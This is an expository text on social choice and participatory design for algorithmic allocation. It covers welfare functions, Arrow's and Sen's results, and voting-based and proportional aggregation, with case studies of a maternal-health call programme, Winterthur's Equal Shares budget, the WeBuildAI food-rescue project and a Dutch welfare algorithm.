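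Letting people say that they can't decide would avoid these distortions, and it can also speed up learning. "I prefer A" shows only that the reasons for A outweigh those for B, whether by a little or a lot. "I can't decide" often shows that the reasons are nearly equal, which narrows down their weights much more. In one set of simulations, software that used such answers had an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 with standard forced choices and 0.34 when undecided answers were thrown away. It made almost no difference whether people could distinguish between being torn and being indifferent.

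These simulated people reported their indecision honestly. Real people might choose "too close to call" to save effort, which could eliminate the advantage. The heart-transplant study is slightly reassuring, because people gave that answer on only 12 of the 260 check questions. Offering the option has little downside, provided that the software treats it as information instead of as a missing answer.

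Flanigan and Si also suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words before they compare any cases, then using the comparisons to work out how much each priority counts. That could reveal a wish for fair shares that the comparisons alone would miss. They have not yet tried this method on real people, and somebody would have to translate "everyone should get a fair share" into a formula.

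### Rejecting every option

A person may also have no trouble deciding, but think all the options are bad. Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi raised this objection to preference surveys in 2020. A survey may ask someone whether a kidney should go to a heavy drinker or a 70-year-old. She may believe that neither drinking nor age should count, and that the government should spend more on finding donors. If she has to choose, the software will record her answer as support for ranking patients by drinking and age.

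One reply is that somebody has to allocate this year's kidneys whatever happens to next year's budget. People who want more donors can still have a view about who should come first in the meantime. This gives the health service a good reason to ask them, but it does not justify treating their answers as approval of the whole arrangement.

Another reply is to let people help write the options. Freedman and colleagues did some of this when they asked people which attributes should not count. But they kept every attribute with enough supporters, and the people who later compared patients had no way to object to the use of age.

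Adding an "I can't decide" button doesn't answer the objection either. If the woman presses it in protest, the software will record that she considers the two patients' claims nearly equal, which is not what she thinks. She needs a separate way to reject the question, and somebody at the health service has to read what she writes there. In the heart-transplant study, 22 people quit after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. Most were probably busy or bored, but if any left because they objected to the choices, the published weights don't reflect that.

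## Settling conflicts between goals and between people

The heart-transplant researchers scored each policy with a weighted sum of six objectives, using the average of 26 people's weights. The sum determined how many years of life a policy could give up for more transplants among disadvantaged patients, and the average determined how much each participant's priorities counted against the others'. Other formulas would have resolved these conflicts between goals and between people differently, even with the same answers from the 26 participants.

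### Three formulas and three winners

Suppose a maternal-health charity has three ways of dividing its phone calls between younger and older mothers. For each option, a group's score is the number of extra messages it would hear, in thousands.

| Option | Younger mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

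The sum picks X, the product picks Y and the minimum picks Z.

A fourth option worth 6 to the younger mothers and 2 to the older ones would be easy to reject, because Y is better for both groups. An option is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. X, Y and Z are all on the frontier. An option worth 11 to the younger mothers and nothing to the older ones would be on it too, so being on the frontier doesn't make an option fair.

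All three formulas belong to one family, the generalised p-mean:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where each s is one group's score and p can be any number up to 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. Economists call it the utilitarian welfare function. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the nth root of the product, known as the Nash welfare function after the mathematician John Nash. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which is the egalitarian welfare function. The lower p is, the more priority the worse-off group gets. In the example, X wins if p is above about 0.73, Z wins if it is below about −1.6, and Y wins in between.

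Both formulas have awkward consequences. Maximizing the sum would mean taking 2,000 messages from the older mothers to give the younger ones 3,000. Maximizing the minimum would mean taking any number of messages from the younger mothers to give the older ones one more, as long as the younger ones stayed ahead.

The scores also depend on judgements that someone makes before applying any formula. Suppose the charity decides that a message is worth twice as much to an older mother because her pregnancy carries more risk. The options become (10, 2), (7, 6) and (4, 8), and Y scores highest under all three formulas. Y already had the highest product, and doubling one group's scores doubles every product, so the ranking by product stays the same. But that ranking can change with where the scale starts. If each group already hears 20,000 messages and the charity adds those to the original scores,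 X scores 30 × 21 = 630 and Y scores 27 × 23 = 621.

### A language model proposes and a formula chooses

ARMMAN's planning software gives one point for every woman engaged in a week. Staff could steer calls towards low-income women by giving more points for them, but it is hard to predict how a change in the points will change the call list. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, built a system that lets someone type a request instead, such as giving priority to low-income women and older women. They call it the Social Choice Language Model. It works in four steps:

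1. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, writes four reward functions, which are short programs that set the points for each woman.
2. The software simulates the calls that each one would produce. The language model picks the best and uses it as a starting point for four more, until there are 20 candidates.
3. A separate component, the adjudicator, scores every candidate on each part of the request, here once for low-income women and once for older women.
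4. The adjudicator picks a winner with a welfare function that the user has selected: the sum, the product or the minimum.

In an earlier system, the language model also made the final choice of reward function. Verma and colleagues found that it sometimes picked ones off the Pareto frontier, including some that harmed one of the groups it was supposed to help.

The researchers tested the new system on a simulated programme with 2,100 women and 210 calls in each of 12 rounds. The women's income, education, age and listening habits came from ARMMAN's records. The researchers invented the effects of the calls, because ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate them well. Across 12 requests, each tried on 15 versions of the programme, the system beat three methods that relied on a language model alone, both on the two groups' combined gain and on the smaller of their gains, whichever welfare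 function it used. The system did worse when a language model scored the candidates from 1 to 5 in place of the simulations, but it still beat the other methods.

Helping one group can also take calls away from groups the request didn't cover. For example, giving priority to low-income women reduced listening among highly educated women. The researchers therefore tried adding the goal of keeping other groups' listening unchanged.

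| Method | Change in listening among priority groups | Unintended shift among other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | +6.8% | 0.30 |
| Earlier system, asked to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model | +13.1% | 0.32 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with side effects as an extra goal | +15.4% | 0.10 |

Asking the earlier system to avoid side effects eliminated the benefit to the priority groups and barely reduced the side effects. Giving the adjudicator the same goal cut the side effects by about two thirds. The rise from 13.1 to 15.4 per cent may be due to chance.

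These results are a good reason to make the final choice with a formula that people can inspect instead of with the language model. They don't show that the system would help real mothers, because the effects of the calls were invented.

"The user" in this system is whoever types the request and selects the welfare function. Verma and colleagues have in mind a health worker or someone who runs the programme, not the mothers. The user may also make choices without realising it, because the system measures each group's gain as a percentage of its present level. If low-income women now hear 1,000 messages and older women hear 4,000, another 200 messages count as a 20 per cent gain for the first group and only 5 per cent for the second. Summing these percentages will then tend to favour the group that listens less, which may be a sensible priority but is not one the user asked for.

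### Goals are not voters

Verma and colleagues describe the parts of a request as "voters", although nobody has voted. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, offer a vocabulary that prevents this confusion. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who wrote about standing.) They distinguish three kinds of aggregation:

- Value aggregation combines the considerations that matter into one judgement, as when a planner weighs income against age.
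- Choice aggregation combines different people's preferences into one decision.
- Uncertainty aggregation combines judgements about the different ways things might turn out, or from different moral theories that might be right, usually by weighting each by its probability.

The adjudicator aggregates values with tools designed for elections. A charity that uses it can fairly claim to have balanced two goals, but not to have given low-income and older women an equal voice. Some older women might not want priority.

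The order of the steps can matter too. Suppose option Z's scores of 4 and 4 are averages, because a coin toss will give one group 8 and the other 0. If the charity averages over the coin toss first, the worse-off group scores 4 and Z still wins under the egalitarian rule. If it applies the egalitarian rule to each possible result first, one group always gets nothing, so Z scores 0 and Y wins.

Baum and Slavkovik also argue that some questions should not be settled by aggregation. Sen proposed in 1970 that each person should have the final say on certain personal matters. If a mother doesn't want live calls, the charity has no reason to average her wish with those of 2,099 other women.

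### When majorities disagree with themselves

Suppose the charity does ask people to vote, and three delegates rank the options in Condorcet's circular pattern: ABC, BCA and CAB. The chair could try to settle the matter by holding a vote between two options, then another between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
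| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The chair can produce any result by choosing the order of the votes.

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, counted points instead. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her last. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

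- A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points.
- B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points.
- C gets 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 points.

Under Borda's method, B beats A by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five voters put A first. There is a good case for B, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank A last. But A's three supporters could reasonably reply that they are a majority. A food-rescue project in the United States used Borda's method to combine its participants' models.

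They could also vote tactically by all moving B to the bottom of their rankings, which would give A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. If C dropped out, A would beat B by three votes to two. Including C, which nobody puts first, therefore changes the result, so anyone who can add options has some power over which one wins.

### What Arrow proved

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in their modern form:

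- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the rule always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
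- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

The theorem states that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, with at least two. Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the three delegates found. Borda's method fails the fourth, because removing C reverses the order of A and B. Letting one person decide everything meets the first four but fails the last.

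The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible combination of rankings, but many real combinations cause no trouble. Majority voting works when there are only two options. It also avoids cycles when an odd number of people vote on options that lie along a line, such as how many calls to reserve for mothers who have nearly stopped listening, and each person prefers options closer to her own ideal. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, therefore went too far in concluding that government by the will of the people makes no sense. The theorem is still a serious warning for anyone who wants to build a voting rule into software and apply it to thousands of cases that nobody has foreseen.

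### Sen's way out

Arrow's rules use only rankings. In the 1930s economists came to accept Lionel Robbins's argument that science cannot compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Amartya Sen's award notes that leaving out such comparisons avoided a difficult question but made it impossible to say anything worthwhile about inequality.

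Rankings don't show how much better one option is than another. Younger mothers rank the charity's three options X, Y, Z, and older mothers rank them Z, Y, X. If X left the older mothers with 2.9 instead of 1, it would be much easier to defend choosing X over Y, but both groups' rankings would stay the same. A rule that uses only rankings therefore has to treat the two cases alike.

Sen showed that consistent rules for collective choice without a dictator become possible once people's welfare can be compared. The utilitarian rule, which maximises total welfare, requires comparing people's gains and losses, while the egalitarian rule requires only judging who is worse off. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), Sen describes how economics had discarded such comparisons, and adds that using them only to maximise the total is a poor use of them. For example, if a disability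 makes someone enjoy any given income less, maximising total welfare gives her a smaller share of the money.

Robbins's objection still applies, because the charity must decide how much a message is worth to one mother compared with another, and no measurement will settle that beyond dispute. But rough comparisons, which Sen also studied, can be enough to rule out some options. Suppose the board agrees only that a message is worth between two and five times as much to an older mother as to a younger one. Moving from X to Y takes 3 from the younger mothers and gives the older mothers 2, which is worth at least 4, so Y beats X on total welfare. Moving from Y to Z takes another 3 from the younger mothers and gives the older mothers 1, which is worth between 2 and 5, so either option could be better. The board can rule out X but still has to choose between Y and Z.

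People running public projects often have an easier task than Robbins imagined, because they compare lives saved or complications avoided rather than states of mind. Sen's reply is convincing for these projects but helps less when people disagree about values, such as whether a patient's age should count, because there is no obvious unit for comparing the strength of two moral convictions.

### Models that vote in people's place

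Holding a public vote on every decision, such as who receives each donated kidney, is impractical. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* proposed predicting the votes instead. In this early experiment, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They had about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person. Their method, learned voting, collects comparisons, learns a model of each voter, combines the models into a single summary, and uses the summary to predict how everyone would vote on each new case. They intended the car to use this method only when no technical or legal solution remained.

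Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, with a summary of this kind, Borda's method, majority-style rules and many others all accept the same winner. In the example with five voters, A and B each won under a different rule. The choice of rule seems unimportant here only because combining the models removes that kind of disagreement. The summary describes one typical set of scores with random variation around it, so it can't represent two camps that want different things.

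*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how the averaging affects a minority. Suppose 70 per cent of people would rank kidney patients only by the years of life they would gain, and 30 per cent only by the years they have waited. Averaging gives years gained a weight of 0.7 and years waited a weight of 0.3. The two groups disagree whenever one patient would gain more and the other has waited longer. If those cases are spread evenly, the minority gets its way in about 26 per cent of them, slightly less than its share of the population. The gap grows as the groups' priorities diverge. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow and the angle between the arrows widens from 90 to 150 degrees, the minority gets its way in about 13 per cent of disagreements.

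Dishonest answers make matters much worse. The majority could pretend to believe that a long wait should count against a patient. If it reports weights of about 0.90 for years gained and −0.43 for years waited, the average weight on waiting is zero, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority cannot prevent this by changing its own answers. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority gets its way whenever the two sides reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report.

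The model is deliberately simple, with two groups whose members agree with each other and know what the other group wants. Visitors to a website are unlikely to answer so strategically, though patient groups with a lot at stake might. When people answer honestly, averaging also serves the minority better than a vote on each case, which the majority would win every time.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives to averaging the weights. Taking the median of each weight leaves the majority in full control even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random for each decision and following her model gives the minority its 30 per cent share and gives nobody a reason to lie. But it ignores everyone else, and a patient denied a kidney because of one stranger's opinion would have good reason to complain.

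### Giving minorities their share

A proportional rule applies to a whole series of decisions. Suppose ten people face ten decisions, and seven of them always disagree with the other three. If each person's score is the number of decisions that go her way, the sum of the scores is largest when the seven win all ten decisions. The lowest score is largest when each side wins five. The product of the scores, known as the Nash welfare function, is largest when the seven win seven and the three win three. Maximizing it gives each side its proportional share here, which is perhaps the best argument for using it.

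Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study proportional voting rules in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. Under ordinary voting, a fixed group of 51 per cent can win every decision. Under a proportional rule, a group that makes up 30 per cent of the voters and always agrees should get its way about 30 per cent of the time, though sometimes the guarantee is only that one member of the group approves of that many decisions. In a stronger version, a group of that size that agrees on half the decisions should get its way on at least 15 per cent of all decisions.

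The researchers tested several such rules on the Moral Machine data, with one learned model for each of 197 countries. They also trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country. That model mostly sided with the majority of countries rather than blending their views, choosing the same option as a simple count of the countries' votes in 84 per cent of 100 decisions. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. The researchers had picked cases on which countries strongly disagreed, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary cases. In voting records from general elections in 15 counties of California and Colorado, one proportional rule made the results more equal with almost no loss in voters' average satisfaction.

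No proportional rule can stop people from gaining by misreporting their views. When a rule decides cases as they arrive, their order can also affect the results. That is a serious drawback for a kidney service, which could treat two patients in identical positions differently because the majority had its way in March and the minority had its turn in April. Proportional rules are better suited to decisions that people can sensibly share out, such as which projects to fund, than to decisions that should treat like cases alike.

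*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) suggests a form of protection that would fit the kidney service better. A minority can block a share of the options instead of winning a share of the decisions. With ten possible ranking rules, 35 per cent of the voters could veto three, provided they all found those three unacceptable and preferred each of the other seven to them. The service could then choose one of the remaining rules and apply it to every patient. Dong and colleagues would also exclude options that have too little support or are clearly worse than another option. The required level of support depends on the use, and they mention 40 and 90 per cent as possible thresholds.

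### Equal budgets in Winterthur

The Method of Equal Shares is a proportional rule for dividing money. With a budget B and n voters, each voter starts with B / n of imaginary money. A project can go ahead only if its supporters can pay for it. If u is how much a voter values the project and b is what she has left, the software looks for a price q at which

cost = the sum, over all voters, of the smaller of q × u and b.

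It funds the project with the lowest q, takes the money from its supporters and repeats the process until nobody can afford anything more.

Suppose ten residents have 100,000 francs to spend. Seven want concerts, which cost 10,000 each, and three want a youth club, which costs 30,000. If the most popular projects go first, ten concerts use up the budget. Under Equal Shares, the seven can pay for seven concerts and the three can pay for their club. But if concerts cost 25,000 each, the seven could afford only two and would leave 20,000 unspent. Cities that use the method therefore often need an extra step to spend what is left.

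In Winterthur, Switzerland, a cultural foundation lets residents drawn by lot distribute part of its money. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 of them did this in 2025 using a modified version of the Method of Equal Shares. The members first agreed on eight aims, such as curiosity and learning, support for newcomers, and tradition and history. They then voted on how much weight each aim should have, and the results ranged from 19 per cent for curiosity to 6 per cent for tradition. They also voted on how much of the budget should follow the aims and how much should follow individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent for the aims but averaged almost exactly half, so they split the budget equally between the two.

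In the software, each aim had an imaginary budget. Small groups discussed how well projects served each aim and spent its budget accordingly. Each member also had a personal budget. A puppet theatre that wanted to tour the city by bicycle got its money only because both the groups and the individual voters supported it. Afterwards, members received "receipts" showing which projects their budgets had paid for.

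The committee funded 43 of 121 projects for 378,901 francs. Funding the projects with the most individual votes would have paid for 35, and using only the groups' points would have paid for 33. Yang and Scheurer report that the chosen projects scored 86 on the committee's aims, compared with 71 and 68.5 for these alternatives. Each method averages about two points per project, so the higher total comes from funding more and cheaper projects, not from picking ones that served the aims better. Members might also have voted differently if they had known that the most popular projects would win.

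Some members voted tactically. One ignored projects with no chance of winning, and another gave nothing to projects the groups had already strongly supported. Yang and Scheurer accept that it is debatable whether the result still counts as proportional, because the aims have unequal budgets. The result is proportional to weights the members chose, which is a different standard from giving each person an equal share.

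### Who picks the rule

Winterthur's members set the weights, but the organisers and researchers had already chosen Equal Shares. In the Social Choice Language Model, the user picks the welfare function, so she can try all three and keep the result she likes best.

One way to choose a rule is to list the properties it should have, known as axioms, and adopt whichever rule satisfies them, but people can disagree about the axioms. Sen calls this method "something of an exercise in brinkmanship". Several rules satisfy a short list, and each further axiom rules some out until only one is left. One more axiom may leave none. Anyone who dislikes the one remaining rule can therefore reject the last axiom added. Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments". A supporter of Borda's method may reject one of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, because she thinks a good rule should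 take into account the distance between A and B in people's rankings.

Axioms are still useful for showing the drawbacks of a voting rule. Bachmann and colleagues propose using them to judge any AI system that responds to people's preferences, even if nobody designed it as a voting rule. A board that adopts Borda's method will know that extra options can change the winner, so it can fix the list of options before anyone votes. If it adopts majority voting instead, it will know that it needs a plan for cycles.

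Voting on which voting rule to use leads to the same regress as voting on who may vote. If the five voters in Borda's example already know the result under each method, the three who want A will choose majority rule by three votes to two. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that using a vote to settle a moral question moves the moral choices into the design of the voting procedure, where they are often harder to see.

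People can agree more easily on a rule before they know whom it will favour. In Winterthur, the members settled the eight aims before anyone had applied for money. A maternal-health charity could likewise have its board, with mothers on it, choose and publish a welfare function before health workers type any requests. The board may not need to agree on an exact formula. If its members want to give the worse-off group some extra priority but not absolute priority, and agree that p should lie between −1 and 0.5, Y ranks above X and Z at every value in that range.

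## Participatory design and how much power it gives

People who only answer a survey have less control over the result than Winterthur's residents had, because the researchers decide what to ask. Participatory design means designing a system together with the people it will affect, and it aims to give them more say over the result than a survey does.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) traces participatory design to Scandinavian workplaces in the 1960s, where it was a way to involve workers in planning their jobs and surroundings. Its best-known projects came in the 1970s and 1980s, when unions sought a say over the new technology employers were introducing. A machine can make a skilled job dull or unnecessary, and workers can do little about it if they first see the machine when it arrives. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) explains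 that participatory design, which has its roots in labour organising, explicitly aims to equalise power between designers and the people they design for.

Other ways of involving people can look like participatory design. Suppose the charity that can make 100 calls a week to its 1,000 mothers is designing the screen that tells health workers whom to phone.

- In user research, designers watch health workers try out the screen and then decide what to change.
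- In consultation, the charity asks health workers and mothers what should count in choosing who gets a call, but stays free to ignore the answers.
- In value sensitive design, designers work out what matters to everyone the system affects, including mothers who never see the screen, and try to build it in. They might learn that women who share a phone with their husbands worry about privacy.
- In participatory design, health workers and mothers work on the system with the designers. They might conclude that the charity needs a number mothers can ring, not a better call list.

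*Voices in the Loop* (2026) counts a project as participatory AI only if it has a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, its use or its oversight. User testing without such influence doesn't count. Outsiders can check this fairly easily, but the standard is low because influence over any one of these decisions is enough.

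### A ladder and four modes

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about American programmes to improve poor city neighbourhoods, arranged the kinds of citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs, from lowest to highest: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein did not count manipulation or therapy as participation, because officials use them to win people round or to "cure" them of their complaints. Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism, because citizens may speak, and even sit on a committee, but officials can still overrule them. Citizens have real power over the decision only from partnership upwards. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which could object to Smart Check but not stop it, would belong in the middle of the ladder.

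Delgado and colleagues drew on Arnstein and on nine traditions of participation to describe four modes for AI projects.

| Mode | What people do | In the phone project |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Mothers rank three rules for choosing who gets a call |
| Include | Discuss options that others have drawn up | Mothers debate the three rules with staff |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Mothers and staff write the rules together |
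| Own | Decide how the process will run as well as its result | Mothers decide what the project is for and how to settle disputes |

A single project can reach different modes in different respects. The charity might let mothers write the rules but hand-pick the mothers who take part. Delgado and colleagues therefore ask four questions about each project: why it involves people, what is open to their input, who takes part and in what form. They don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

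### What eighty projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues found 80 computing conference papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. Two of the researchers coded each paper on the four questions and settled disagreements by discussion. Because they coded each question separately, their figures show which kinds of influence were common but not how many projects reached each mode overall.

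| Question | Common answers (papers out of 80) | Rare answers (papers out of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Why involve people? | To improve the user's experience (80); to fit the system to people's preferences and values (52) | To shape the system's scope and purpose (8) |
| What could they influence? | The user interface (80) | The type of model, its inputs, objective or thresholds (8); whether to use AI at all (0) |
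| Who took part? | People whom the project's leaders chose (74) | People found through an established relationship with a community (6) |
| In what form? | Surveys, interviews, role play and similar ways of learning preferences (68) | Repeated work with the same people (18); early discussion of how participation should work (0) |

Most participation in these projects was consultation. Nine in ten projects gave participants no say over the objective or the threshold, the choices that determine which mother gets a call or which family loses its food parcels. Of the 68 projects that asked about preferences, 57 asked only once.

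The search found no cases of ruling out AI, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a community that turned down an AI system would rarely leave behind a paper describing its design. Delgado and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed projects described in journals or policy reports.

They then interviewed 12 of the researchers behind these papers about how they found participants. One described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Many projects used stand-ins for the people the system would affect. Teachers played children in one project, and trained actors played patients in another. Using stand-ins can save a team months of work, and a teacher may know a lot about what happens in a classroom, but she may not know what a child would be too embarrassed to tell a robot.

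Some newer evidence points the same way. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects and found that researchers usually recruited the participants, mostly through organisations. The paper lists 24 projects that involved people who would use a system's output and only 14 that involved people it would make decisions about. *The Right to AI* (2025) reviewed nine projects and found that many put sharing knowledge ahead of sharing power. These counts don't establish a trend, because Kim and colleagues picked projects for variety and took some of them from earlier reviews, including the review of 80 papers.

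### Building a model of one's own judgement

WeBuildAI is the best-documented attempt to give people a say over the algorithm itself. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has food to spare, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day and often picks whichever organisation is convenient. As a result, 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

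The charity wanted to spread food more fairly without sending volunteers on much longer drives. It emailed its contacts to find participants, and the researchers chose among those who replied. They began with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. The process had six steps:

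1. The researchers chose the factors. From earlier interviews, they kept those that people had mentioned most and that had reliable data. They included travel time, poverty and access to fresh food in the area served, the size of the organisation, and how long ago it last received a donation.
2. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times, and software worked out how much weight that person gave each factor.
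3. Those who continued also wrote their own rules, giving points for each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model.
4. Fifteen people compared their two models, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better matched their thinking. Ten picked the model learned from their choices and five picked their own rules.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the organisations that could take it, and the Borda rule combines the rankings.
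6. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

What people appeared to want depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but her comparisons favoured short journeys, because they made her think of real deliveries. She chose the model based on her comparisons. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose the one based on his written rules, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers to 50 new comparisons, against 90 per cent for the learned model. He thought policy should rest on principles instead of case-by-case choices. If the researchers had offered only one method, they would have made this choice for both participants.

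### Forty-six votes for three people

The participants also decided how much each group's models should count. All but one thought the weights should depend on a group's role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. They gave staff the most because staff run the service and know it best, and donors the least because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

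The software divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. The participants chose this arrangement themselves, and they had a sensible reason for it. But the people who eat the food did not take part, so they could not argue for a different one. Lee and colleagues left them out because these people had little experience of how the charity matches donations and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the shelters and pantries spoke for them instead.

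The sample was narrow in other ways. All but one participant were white, and all 16 who answered a survey about their background had attended college. Only 15 of the original 23 completed all the individual sessions. The rest dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed, though the system still counted votes generated from their early models.

### Who would have received the food

The researchers tested the combined models on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018, and compared the results with what dispatchers had done.

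| | Dispatchers | Participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance travelled | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

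More food would have gone to poorer areas, and volunteers would have driven slightly less. Fairness and short journeys can conflict, but the dispatchers' usual choices could have been improved on both.

The distance figures may be too favourable. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or couldn't take that kind of food, but others might have refused a donation for reasons the data didn't show. For example, a dispatcher might have sent bread six miles because a nearer pantry had already refused it.

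The results also don't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing organisations at random would have brought the inequality score down to 32, lower than the models did. An engineer who consulted nobody could have written a rule that favoured poor areas, nearby organisations and those that had waited longest. Such a rule might have done about as well, but Lee and colleagues did not test one.

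There is better evidence that participation changed what the staff knew. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave just as much weight to recipients' needs. One staff member wondered whether the charity had been hearing mainly from people who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed with each other about poverty and whether to favour larger organisations.

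### What became of the system

Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into service, but the tool that dispatchers later received, Suggested Nonprofits, seems to be simpler. It belongs to Food Rescue Hero, a software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to research with Lee and a colleague, but describes an ordinary ranking and does not mention models that vote. Dispatchers still choose who gets the food, but the software first removes organisations that are closed or can't take it, then moves others up the list if they are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while.

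The ranking leaves out local food insecurity because not every area the platform serves has consistent data on it, a reasonable obstacle for a tool used in many cities. This leaves distance and time since the last donation as the two factors that move an organisation up the list. The charity's staff had weighted these two most heavily in 2019, while volunteers, donors and recipient organisations had spread their weight more evenly, including over poverty and access to food. So, even if nobody intended it, the tool in use looks more like the staff's models than anyone else's.

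The tool may still have helped. In *People Over Algorithms*, written for Food Rescue Hero, Ridge reports that deliveries have doubled since the tool's launch at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the tool. Sites selected because of a bad spell tend to do better afterwards anyway, and doubling may mean going from one delivery to two.

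### Mapping a welfare algorithm from the outside

People can also take part in examining a system that already exists. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) describes such an exercise in an unnamed Dutch city, where caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written out from the law and, unlike Smart Check, does not learn from past cases. The city lists it in a public register of algorithms.

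Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff, two members of the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles complaints against the city, and two people from civil-society groups. Six joined the three-hour mapping workshops, where municipal staff met separately from the others. The researchers gave each person a large printed map, based mainly on the register, of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, and asked what was missing. They later merged the six annotated maps and used the combined map to work out how the safeguards might fail.

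Each group noticed different gaps in the map. Municipal staff added the chain of political control, from the aldermen who commission and approve such systems up to the national parliament. The civil-society participants added places to complain, such as the data protection authority and the courts, and asked who had carried out the risk assessments and for which version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added the least, because they care more about how a decision affects a person than about how the system works. One of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

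An ombudsman's researcher also raised the problem of out-of-date records. De Troya and colleagues turned this into a scenario where Avola applies the law correctly to old data, the caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", and someone wrongly loses benefits. The city might not notice a pattern of such mistakes. Its assessment of Avola gave no error rate, on the grounds that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

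No welfare recipients took part. De Troya and colleagues chose organisations that already act on citizens' behalf, because someone who has been wronged often needs legal or technical help to prove it. This is a better reason than convenience for using stand-ins, and an ombudsman has powers that a welfare recipient lacks. But a recipient might have known which letters people find confusing, or how long it takes to get a mistake corrected.

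The two projects gave their participants very different things to change.

| Group | What it could change in the project | What power it had outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Food charity's staff | 46% of the models' vote | Choosing who gets each donation and whether to use the system |
| Recipient organisations | 24% of the vote | Refusing a donation |
| Volunteers | 19% of the vote | Declining to drive |
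| Donors | 11% of the vote | Giving their food elsewhere |
| People who eat the food | Nothing directly | Very little |
| Municipal staff | The map | Running Avola and the register, and advising the aldermen |
| Ombudsman's staff | The map | Investigating the city, which must cooperate |
| Civil-society groups | The map | Research, campaigns and court cases, but no formal authority |
| Welfare recipients | Nothing directly | Complaints and court cases |

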